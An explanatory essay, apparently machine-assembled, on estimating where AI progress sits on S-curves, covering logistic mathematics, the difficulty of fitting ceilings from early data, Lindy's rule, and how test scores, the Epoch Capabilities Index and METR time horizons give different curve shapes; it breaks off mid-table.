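# Estimating where AI is on an S-curve when models, tools, compute and adoption move at different rates

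## What an S-curve is, and which AI curves are in question

An S-curve, or logistic curve, describes growth that begins almost exponentially, slows after a midpoint and levels off at a ceiling. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst worked out its equation between 1838 and 1847 to describe populations that run short of food or space. Epidemiologists have since fitted the curve to infections, and economists to the spread of new technologies.

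People ask whether AI is near the bottom of its S-curve, with most of the growth to come, or near the top. The question has no single answer because at least four things are growing at different speeds: what the best AI models can do, the tools built around the models, the computing power available to train and run them, and how much people use them. Each may have its own ceiling, and a change in one can speed up or slow down the others.

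### The logistic equation

Verhulst's equation gives the speed of growth at every moment:

dy/dt = r · y · (1 − y/K)

Here y is the quantity that grows, dy/dt is the amount it gains per unit of time, r is the growth rate it would have without a limit, and K is the ceiling. The term r · y gives exponential growth. For example, the more owners a product has, the more neighbours hear about it. While y is tiny next to K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y approaches K, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth stops.

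The current level divided by the ceiling, y/K, is the position, a number p between 0 and 1. The equation becomes easy to solve if one follows the odds, p/(1 − p), which compare the part of the ceiling already filled with the part still empty. The odds grow exponentially at rate r from beginning to end, even while y itself is flattening out. Turning the odds back into a level gives the solution:

y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

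The midpoint, t₀, is the time when the odds reach 1. At t₀, y is half of K and absolute growth is fastest.

Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 households own a heat pump and every household will eventually buy one, so K = 10,000. Suppose also that r = 1 per year, so unhindered growth would multiply the number of owners by about 2.72 each year. The odds start at 1 to 99 and reach 1 to 1 after 4.6 years.

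| Year | Owners | Position | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 | |
| 1 | 267 | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 695 | 0.07 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 1,687 | 0.17 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 3,555 | 0.36 | 2.11 |
| 5 | 5,999 | 0.60 | 1.69 |
| 6 | 8,030 | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| 7 | 9,172 | 0.92 | 1.14 |
| 8 | 9,679 | 0.97 | 1.06 |

Pure exponential growth would have produced 272 owners after one year, five more than the S-curve does, and a few miscounted households would hide the difference. Early figures therefore give a good estimate of r but almost no information about K. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) works through the mathematics of this problem. The last column shows proportional growth, which on a logistic curve equals r(1 − p), so it falls continuously from the first year and is down to half its starting rate at the midpoint.

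Two people can agree on every number in the table and still disagree about the town's stage, because "early" and "late" have no fixed place on the curve. Levinson's *The ‘b’s’ Knees* compares the rules different fields use to date the start and end of rapid growth, and shows that several of them amount to choosing a percentage of the ceiling. Researchers who study technology diffusion often use 10% and 90%. A geometric rule extends the curve's steepest slope as a straight line until it meets zero and the ceiling, which gives 12% and 88%. Another rule uses the points where growth is speeding up or slowing down fastest, which gives 21% and 79%. In year 3 the town is at 17%, so it has entered its rapid phase under the 10% rule but is still early under the 21% rule.

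Real growth need not follow Verhulst's curve either. The Gompertz curve, for example, grows fastest at about 37% of its ceiling, then slowly levels off over a long period. On that curve, someone who assumes that half the growth is still to come when the growth rate peaks would underestimate how much remains.

### Performance curves and diffusion curves

Writers on technology use the word "S-curve" for two different graphs, and a good deal of confusion about AI comes from sliding between them.

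Richard Foster, a consultant at McKinsey, popularised the first, the technology S-curve, in the 1980s. It tracks a technology's performance, such as the speed of a chip or the efficiency of an engine. The Open University's *Innovation and the S-curve* puts performance on the vertical axis and effort on the horizontal axis, where effort may mean time or the resources people put into development. Progress is slow while engineers learn the basics, quick once they have them, and slow again as the design nears its limits. The curve can look different depending on whether effort is measured in time or money. If spending doubles every year, performance can keep climbing steadily over time even as each extra dollar brings less improvement.

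The other graph, from the sociologist Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), shows the share of people who use a technology over time. Imitation drives the growth, and the Bass model, a standard tool of sales forecasting, describes this process with an equation. The ceiling is the share of the population that will ever adopt the technology. The evidence for a common shape is strong here. In *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026) studied 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found their curves remarkably alike. The Bertalanffy-Richards curve, a more flexible relative of the logistic curve, fitted them well.

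Cars show that a technology can be at very different points on its performance and diffusion curves. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, a researcher on emerging technologies describes the electric car as a case where "the technology is ready" and the charging network is not. Such a car can be well along its performance curve and still near the bottom of its diffusion curve. Hybrids won market share much faster because drivers could fill them up at existing petrol stations. Petrol cars, by contrast, kept improving long after most of the households that wanted one had one. Better engines and fuels took them to 30 or 40 miles per gallon, which few people had thought possible 10 or 15 years earlier.

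The missing charging network was the obstacle, rather than the quality of the car or the number of willing buyers, so a third factor can also set the pace. Understanding AI's counterpart to that network requires a rough idea of how a model is made and run.

### How a language model is trained and put to work

Most of the AI systems whose progress people argue about are language models, large networks of adjustable numbers that produce text and computer code. A model gets most of its knowledge of language and the world from pretraining, in which developers have the network predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of writing and adjust the numbers a little after each batch of predictions. The average error that remains is called the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on another scale.

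Post-training turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions and solves problems. Developers train it on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm.

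An agent is a finished model running inside a harness, a program that gives it tools, memory, instructions and repeated attempts. The model writes a command, the harness carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is done or the budget runs out. Running a finished model, with or without a harness, is called inference, and each run uses computing power.

### The four AI curves and their speeds

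The capability curve tracks what the best models can do on some stated measure. The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, computes it mainly for software work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly a tenfold increase per year. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks.

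The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

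In 2025 METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for the period since 2019. The tasks have changed since then, but if the acceleration is real, a single logistic curve cannot describe the whole record, because the proportional growth rate of such a curve only falls. The pace also applies only to particular kinds of work. Newsroom America reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Other measures are not expressed in doublings. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI computes by placing many benchmarks on one scale, is measured in points. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set the index's record of 174.

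For the compute curve, which tracks the supply of computing power, Epoch AI publishes two growth rates. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, measures the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, by Emberson, measures the total capacity available, which has grown about 3.3-fold per year since 2022. The two rates are compatible because sales surged in 2023, a year that only Emberson's estimate covers, and the total includes chips sold in earlier years. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold per year, growth in the total must gradually slow towards the same rate.

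Anyone who quotes one of these numbers has to say which quantity it refers to. Tankwa (2026), in *Interpreting diffusion curves in sociotechnical transitions*, lists mixing cumulative stocks, annual additions and market shares among the recurrent errors in reading S-curves. For example, Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, fitted one S-curve to Microsoft's quarterly revenue and another to the running total of the same revenue, and got very different forecasts for the company.

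The tooling curve covers improvement in the software, interfaces and working practices around models, the counterpart of the charging network. It has no agreed unit, so its speed has to be measured by proxy. The closest is Li's estimate, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, of how much agent work the world's AI chips can handle. That capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of raw power could handle about 1.8 times as much agent work. Better software for running models probably accounts for part of the gain, but another part may come from hardware features, such as faster memory, that a count of arithmetic operations misses. The figure also doesn't measure whether harnesses have become better at organising a task, so it is only a rough indication of progress in one part of tooling.

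Adoption, the last of the four, has both breadth (how many people and organisations use AI) and depth (how much each of them uses it). Depth seems to be increasing very quickly. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. If Li's 4.6-fold growth is a fair measure of that capacity, demand is growing by more than 4.6-fold per year. This bound is loose because it combines two separate estimates, and it doesn't measure breadth. A programmer who replaces one chatbot with ten agents multiplies the tokens used without adding a user, so Rogers's curve would not move.

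These speeds can't be ranked against each other, because a tenfold rise in task length and a 2.5-fold rise in chip sales are in different units, and the value of each depends on what people do with it. Speed also isn't enough to locate a position on an S-curve, which depends on the curve's ceiling. Modis requires a well-defined thing that multiplies and a limited space for it to fill before anyone fits an S-curve. The share of people who use AI meets both conditions, since it cannot exceed 100%. Money, power or manufacturing must limit chip supply at some level, but nobody can determine that level from sales figures. Task length has no maximum built into its definition, and tooling has no well-defined thing that multiplies. "Halfway up the S-curve" is therefore a meaningful claim about the share of users, but it means little for chip supply, task length or tooling until the speaker names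 a measure and defends a ceiling.

### Model progress and deployment progress

Results with AI can improve through model progress or deployment progress. Model progress is the change in results that comes from a better model, with tools, users and tasks held fixed. Deployment progress is the change that comes from better tools, wider access or more skilled use, with the model held fixed.

Suppose a law firm uses an agent to look for errors in contracts. Last year the agent caught 60 of every 100 errors the firm planted as a test, and this year it catches 80. If the firm replaced the model but kept the same harness, instructions, lawyers and test contracts, the extra 20 are model progress. If it kept the old model but let the agent search the firm's past contracts, they are deployment progress. Most firms change both within a year and record only the new score, which doesn't show how much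 each change contributed.

Even the capability curve is mixed in this way. To measure how long a task a model can complete, METR has to run it in a harness with some set of tools and some limit on attempts, so the measured time horizon depends on both the model and the harness.

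## Why early data do not reveal the ceiling or the midpoint

Forecasters often estimate an unknown ceiling by fitting a logistic curve to the data so far. This works badly early on the curve, because the ceiling barely affects the data until growth has visibly slowed.

### How little an early curve bends

While the position p is tiny, it almost equals the odds, p/(1 − p), which grow exponentially throughout. The exponential that the curve follows at first is therefore the ceiling times the odds, E = K · p/(1 − p). Dividing the actual level, y = K · p, by E gives:

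y/E = 1 − p = 1 − y/K

A logistic curve starts out close to an exponential and falls below it by a percentage equal to the share of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below the exponential, and at the midpoint it is 50% below. Errors of 5% are common in sales figures and case counts, and they are large enough to hide the bend in data that stop at 5% of the ceiling.

Even much better data may not determine the ceiling, because a fitting program must also estimate the growth rate, and a slightly lower growth rate looks almost the same as a slight bend in the curve. Suppose a payment app has published its number of users for years 0 to 5. The table compares two logistic curves, with ceilings of 100 million and 1,000 million users. The odds grow by 60% per year on the lower curve and 58.7% on the higher one.

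| Year | Users in millions, ceiling 100 | Users in millions, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 3.17 | 3.16 |
| 5 | 4.98 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 35 | 48 |
| 15 | 85 | 338 |
| 20 | 98 | 837 |

Up to year 5, the curves differ by at most 0.7%, so an analyst would need user counts accurate to a fraction of one percent to tell them apart. By year 20, one forecast is more than eight times the other.

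The midpoints, at 11.3 years for the lower curve and 16.5 for the higher one, are much closer together than the ceilings. If the early exponential stays the same, each doubling of the ceiling delays the midpoint by one early doubling time. When growth is very fast, even enormous uncertainty about the ceiling therefore means only a few years of uncertainty about the midpoint. If the time horizon of AI models followed a logistic curve and doubled every 3.6 months early on, a ceiling a thousand times higher would delay the midpoint by only about three years.

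Even data that reach the midpoint can fail to show whether growth has a ceiling. The logistic curve 1/(1 + e^(−x)) has a ceiling of 1 and its midpoint at x = 0. The exponential 0.51 · e^(0.69x) has no ceiling, yet up to x = 0 the two curves differ by less than 0.02, or 2% of the logistic curve's ceiling. Measurements with errors of a few hundredths would not distinguish them, although very precise counts from far to the left of the midpoint would, because the curves differ a lot in proportion there.

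### Fits to simulated data

Simulated data let researchers check a fit against a known ceiling. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) took a curve with a ceiling of 1 and its midpoint at time 0, picked 16 random times, added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05 and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software found no answer when all the points came from before time −2, where the curve is at 12% of its ceiling, or when they extended to the midpoint. With points up to time 2, or 88% of the ceiling, the estimates ranged from 0.83 to 1.70, and with points up to time 3, or 95%, they ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

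Sandberg and colleagues ran a similar test with five points from before the midpoint and errors of the same size. They used Bayesian estimation, which starts from a range of possible values (the prior) and weights each by how well it fits the data. The true ceiling was 1, and over 500 runs the estimates averaged 0.88, or 1.04 when the true growth rate was supplied. Those averages make the method look better than it is, because the prior gave equal weight to every ceiling from 0 to 2. Its average was therefore correct before any data were added, and it excluded every ceiling more than twice the true one. The researchers also warn that the uncertainty in a single run is far larger than the averages suggest.

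Early fits tend to put the ceiling too low. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated 10,000 data sets of 50 observations each, with errors of roughly 10%. When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the median estimate was 0.4 times the true ceiling, and three quarters of the estimates were below about 0.55 times the true ceiling. The true midpoint was ten years away, but the typical fit put it seven years away. The bias lasted until the data reached 30–40% of the ceiling, while estimates of the growth rate were about right throughout. Ordinary least-squares fitting of the raw levels, a more common method, had a better median estimate, at 0.7 times the true ceiling, but the middle half of its estimates ranged from 0.2 to 20 times the true ceiling.

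Sandberg and colleagues found that, in a simulated epidemic, each new curve fit placed the midpoint close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Someone who refits a curve every year can therefore conclude every year that growth is about to slow.

Cook and Wagenvoort gave the software the right kind of curve to fit, but real forecasters can't be sure they have the right one. Three error-free points determine a logistic curve, but only if the curve really is logistic. Sandberg and colleagues describe an S-curve that grows exactly exponentially until it reaches half its ceiling and then starts to slow. Even unlimited, error-free data from below that halfway level would contain no information about the ceiling.

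They also simulated two epidemics in a population with a small group (10% of people) and a large one (90%). In one, most of the large group was immune. In the other, nobody in the large group was immune, but its members took ten days to become infectious. Case counts matched for about 18 days and then diverged sharply. The same can happen with a new technology if its early adopters differ from everyone else, because early sales come only from the early adopters.

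### Real forecasts of a slowdown

Some well-known forecasts have put the bend too early. The geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, while production kept increasing. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 used a logistic model to predict a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections. When Sandberg and colleagues described that prediction in 2021, the count was at least ten times as high.

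Scott Alexander's essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) adds the examples of solar power and birth rates, along with a sigmoid fit to METR's time horizons that a later section discusses. The solar forecasts came from the International Energy Agency's (IEA) annual *World Energy Outlook*. Actual installations kept growing rapidly, but according to *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the agency's main scenario kept annual installations near their current level, and each new edition raised the starting point but left the line flat. The 2018 edition even projected a steady decline in installations until 2035, as pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) reported.

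Alexander writes that the United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon level off, but the rates have kept falling. They may have levelled off in South Korea in 2025, but they have not yet done so in Colombia or Chile.

Alexander uses the air speed record as an example of growth that did level off. The record rose through three or four generations of aircraft engines, each of which improved until it neared its limits and a better design replaced it. The last design, the ramjet, reached about 3,500 km/h, and nobody has since had enough commercial or political reason to pay for something faster. Someone who extrapolated from the years of rapid growth would have badly overestimated today's speeds. The ceiling depended on money as well as physics, so even an engineer who knew everything about ramjets would have had to guess whether anyone would fund their successor.

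These cases don't show how often people predict a bend too early. Alexander collected the failures for a mock "hall of fame" of misidentified sigmoids, which excluded forecasts that got the bend right. Sandberg and colleagues likewise chose oil and COVID-19 to illustrate a problem they had already identified. Results are more mixed in a broader sample of forecasts. A study of every *World Energy Outlook* from 1993 to 2022, reported by pv magazine in 2025, found that the International Energy Agency had greatly underestimated solar power but had been largely accurate about total energy demand.

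Some forecasts failed for reasons other than curve fitting. The IEA raised its forecast for renewable growth by 76% between 2020 and 2022, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*, and attributed the record 2022 revision to the energy crisis and the new policies that followed it. No curve fitted to earlier solar data could have anticipated those. Wagenvoort's simulations are better evidence that curve fitting tends to underestimate ceilings, because they include every fit, good or bad, and the process generating the data stays the same throughout.

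### What narrows the range

Cook's results show that observations from past the midpoint help most in estimating the curve. A few points spread along the whole curve are more useful than many clustered at one end.

Modis, who by 2007 had been fitting logistic curves almost daily for 22 years, defends the practice provided that forecasters publish proper error estimates. His rule of thumb is that if the data cover about half the curve and each point is accurate to about 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one with 95% confidence. The simulation study behind the rule, *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Debecker and Modis, 1994), gives the confidence as 90%. Modis's forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years. When critics called it inaccurate, he replied that the miss was smaller than the error he should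 have expected.

That is a fair defence of fits to half-complete curves, but it doesn't help someone find out whether a curve is half complete, because the share of the curve that the data cover depends on the unknown ceiling. A sustained fall in absolute growth is a sign that the midpoint has passed, although a recession or a shortage can also reduce growth for a while.

Modis also recognises the bias towards low ceilings. To offset it, he runs several fits with different weights on the data points and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound. This makes sense if the forces that slow growth strengthen at least in proportion to the level, as they do on a logistic curve. If those forces act strongly from the start and then level off, the estimate may be too high.

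A forecaster can sometimes avoid the problem by arguing for a ceiling from outside the data. An epidemic cannot infect more people than exist, and a simple theory gives a tighter figure. If each case initially infects R₀ others and people mix at random, infections stop growing once a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of the population has had the disease, which is two thirds for R₀ = 3. Given a ceiling, the forecaster can divide the current level by it to find the position on the curve, then use the growth rate to calculate the date of the midpoint. But the argument has to give a number. Everyone who predicted peak oil was right that the Earth contains a finite amount of it, but they couldn't work out from that alone how much people would find and be able to extract.

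A forecaster who doesn't know the ceiling can use a prior based on similar cases instead, but a vague prior is not enough. A reader of Cook's post used a vague prior to fit a curve to 10,000 simulated observations from its early part. The fit estimated the growth rate precisely but left the ceiling and midpoint very uncertain, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint fitted the data equally well. Priors based on real evidence do better. Wagenvoort used the histories of 120 technologies to forecast how much useful energy solar power will supply in 2050. The median forecast is about 80,000 terawatt-hours per year, roughly all the useful energy the world consumes today, and the 90% interval runs from 13,000 to 470,000.

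The top of that interval is 36 times the bottom. Forecasts from the early part of a curve can easily be this uncertain, so a single number is misleading. *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models* (Karami, Smirnova and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring the uncertainty in a model parameter by dividing the upper end of its confidence interval by the lower end and taking the base-10 logarithm. A score of 1 means that the ends differ by a factor of ten. In the paper's tests, scores generally fell as more of the curve became visible. A low score doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a narrow interval can still miss the true value, especially if the model has the wrong shape.

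### Lindy's rule as a fallback

If nobody understands a process well enough to argue for a ceiling, a forecaster can fall back on Lindy's rule and expect the process to last about as long again as it already has. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) recounts how the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned this way at the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott assumed that his visit fell at a random moment in the Wall's life, which meant a 50% chance that it would stand for between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it stood for another 20.

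Alexander applies the rule to AI progress, dating the current trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, the fraction of that life already over is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will end within two years only if it lasts less than nine years in total, which means more than 7/9 of its life is already over. The chance of that is 1 − 7/9, or about 22%.

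The result is sensitive to the starting date. Alexander notes that one could also start with GPT-1, OpenAI's first model of this type, which he dates to 2017. That would make the trend nine years old and lower the chance to 18%. Someone who believes a new, faster trend began two years ago would get 50%.

The answer also depends on what "about as long again" means. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that the median remaining life and the average remaining life cannot both always equal the current age. If the median does, the chance of surviving falls in inverse proportion to total age, which gives Alexander's 22%. If the average does, the chance falls in inverse proportion to the square of total age, which gives 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%. Alexander says the rule holds "on average", but his 22% uses the median version.

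The most serious objection to Gott's rule is that people usually know something about how long a process can last. *Predicting future duration from present age* (Caves, 2008) argues that the rule is justified only when no time scale is identifiable. To test Gott's confidence in the rule, Caves listed 24 dogs owned by members of his department and offered Gott $1,000 bets that each of the six oldest would die before reaching twice its current age. The rule gave each dog a 50% chance of living that long, and Caves offered odds of 2 to 1 in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and all six dogs had died by 2008.

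Dogs age, so their risk of dying rises with time. Ord finds that the Lindy effect still holds under some increases in risk, as long as the overall level of risk is uncertain, but it disappears when the risk grows exponentially, as it does for elderly people. AI progress could resemble ageing if it needs spending to keep multiplying, because each year would be harder to pay for than the last. Facts about construction times, chip supply and budgets should therefore replace the rule where they are available. Alexander agrees, and offers the 22% only for people who distrust all such models.

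Alexander's version of the rule estimates how long a trend will last before it changes shape, whether by slowing down or speeding up. On his assumptions, the chance that AI progress slows within two years is therefore at most 22%, and lower if a speed-up is possible.

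## How the choice of measure changes the shape of the curve

The shape of a curve fitted to AI capability depends on what researchers measure. The same models have produced an S-curve when researchers used percentages on tests, roughly a straight line when they used points on an index, and an exponential when they used hours of human work.

### Why test scores flatten

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and keeps mostly unpublished. To write each problem in Tier 4, the hardest part, professors and postdocs typically spent a few weeks on research and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer. Epoch AI once wrote that some of the problems might resist AI for decades, and when it launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according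 to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news article. Astra also solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier model, and Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated, meaning it no longer separates the best models.

AI mathematics scores rose slowly at first, then very fast, then slowly again near the top. A test has a fixed number of questions, so scores can't exceed 100% and have to flatten once models solve nearly all of them, whatever happens to the models' underlying ability. A score of 98% therefore doesn't mean that AI mathematics has reached 98% of its ceiling.

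Item response theory, a method from educational testing, makes this precise. It gives the chance of a correct answer as:

p = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which sets how quickly the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The same formula can describe a whole test, with p as the expected score.

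Suppose ability grows by a fixed amount g every year and matches the test's difficulty at time t₀. The expected score is then 1/(1 + e^(−ag(t − t₀))), where a measures how sharply the score rises with ability. This is Verhulst's logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and a growth rate of a · g. Ability has no ceiling here, so the S-shape comes entirely from the test. The steepness also depends partly on the test, because a is higher when the questions are similar in difficulty.

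The next table sets a = 1 and b = 0 and compares steady progress with progress whose yearly gains keep doubling.

| Year | Steady ability | Score | Accelerating ability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | −3.0 | 5% |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | −2.8 | 6% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | −2.4 | 8% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | −1.6 | 17% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 0.0 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 3.2 | 96% |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 9.6 | 100% |

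In the last year of the accelerating case, ability grows more than in all earlier years combined, but the score rises only four points.

An analyst can remove the bend by converting each score p to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If the formula holds, the log odds equal a(θ − b), so they rise linearly with ability. The table below shows the converted scores for Tier 4. GPT-5 Pro's score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5.4 Pro's from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and the others from 量子位.

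| Model | Tier 4 score | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | 5% | −2.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 3.7 |

In percentage points, the step from Claude Fable 5 to GPT-6 Astra is about a sixth of the step from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.6 Sol. In log odds it is about 70% as large, so the apparent levelling off mostly disappears. Neither step is a clean measurement, because Epoch AI repaired the test between GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, and a single problem can change the log odds substantially near the top of the scale. The repaired version has 41 private problems, and Astra's score matches 40 correct answers. With 39, its log odds would have been 3.0, and the step from Fable 5 to Astra would have been half as large.

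### Joining many tests into one index

A single test covers only a narrow range of ability, but tests of different difficulty can together cover a wider range if some models take more than one. Suppose model A scores 50% on an easy test, model B scores 88% on the easy test and 12% on a hard one, and model C scores 50% on the hard one. If both tests have a slope of 1, B's ability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and two units below the hard test's. C is therefore four units above A, although they never took the same test.

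Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They estimated the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduced the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same approach to data that Epoch AI keeps updating. It now uses Bayesian estimation, which Barry (2026) introduced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* to make the index's margins of error more reliable.

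The data don't determine the zero or the unit of such an index, so the developers have to choose them. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy benchmark, to 0, which put GPT-5 at about 2.65. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the current index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, a score of 150 doesn't mean that a model is "15% more capable" than one with 130.

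Two benchmarks on the index show how much the choice of test affects the apparent speed of progress. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As a model's index rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The same 10-point rise would look like a breakthrough to someone who follows only ARC-AGI and like moderate improvement to someone who follows only WeirdML.

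Reducing capability to one number also hides differences between skills. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 is two points behind Astra overall but three points ahead in software engineering. If Epoch AI added several coding benchmarks, Fable would move up even though the model itself had not changed.

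Despite these arbitrary choices, and although Ho and colleagues used no dates in their fit, the best models' abilities on the index rose along a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units per year. When they allowed the line to bend once, the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 in April 2024, just short of the doubling they required before calling something an acceleration. In simulated data with no acceleration, their test still found one 38% of the time on average.

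### From human working time to a time horizon

METR's time horizon uses nearly the same mathematics, but it measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it instead of estimating it from the models' scores. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which used 170 tasks. The shortest, picking out a particular kind of file from a list of four, took people about three seconds, and one of the long ones, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, took about eight hours.

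METR had skilled people attempt the tasks and recorded how long the successful attempts took. The length of a task is the geometric mean of those times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For 21 tasks without usable attempts, the researchers estimated the length themselves. They then ran each AI model about eight times on every task and marked each run as a success or a failure. For tasks that allowed partial credit, they set the pass mark at the level people reached.

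Finally, they fitted a logistic regression for each model:

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, p is the model's chance of success, and β measures how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because when t = h the bracket is zero and p is 50%.

The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. With natural logarithms, those numbers imply a β close to 1, so the odds of success are roughly the 50% horizon divided by the task's length. On a 15-minute task the odds are 59 to 15, or about 80%, while on a four-hour task they are about 1 to 4, or 20%. The 80% horizon is therefore more relevant to someone who needs reliable results, and it was about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon across the models tested. Both horizons doubled at almost the same pace,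 every 213 and 212 days, so the choice between them affects the level of the trend much more than its slope.

A horizon of one hour refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and it doesn't mean that the model can do everything a person does in under an hour. The horizon also depends on which people METR times. On a small set of tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results were consistent with their horizons when tasks were measured by the contractors' times, but worse than expected when they were measured by the staff's.

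### The same models on three scales

METR's formula is item response theory with log h as the ability, log t as the difficulty and β as the slope. It would be odd if the two measures disagreed much, and Ho and colleagues found that their index explains 85% of the variation in log horizons. Their conversion formula, with h in minutes and C for a model's place on the index, is:

h = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

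| Model | Index of Ho and colleagues | Horizon from the formula, minutes | Natural log of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 4 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 1.97 | 15 | 2.7 |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 | 5.2 |

Every gain of 0.19 on the index doubles the time horizon. Steady growth on the index therefore means exponential growth in the horizon in minutes, and steady growth in its logarithm. On the current ECI, a doubling corresponded to about five points when the index launched, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. The conversion is only approximate for any one model. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it gives a horizon of 37 minutes, while METR's figure is 59 minutes.

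The same improvement in AI can therefore look steady on a chart of the ECI and rapidly accelerating on a chart of the time horizon in hours.

### Whether any scale has equal units

Suppose a model's horizon doubles every year and the model is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. Its failures per hour of work are then 0.69 divided by the horizon.

| Year | Horizon, hours | Doublings so far | Failures per hour |
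|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 0.09 |

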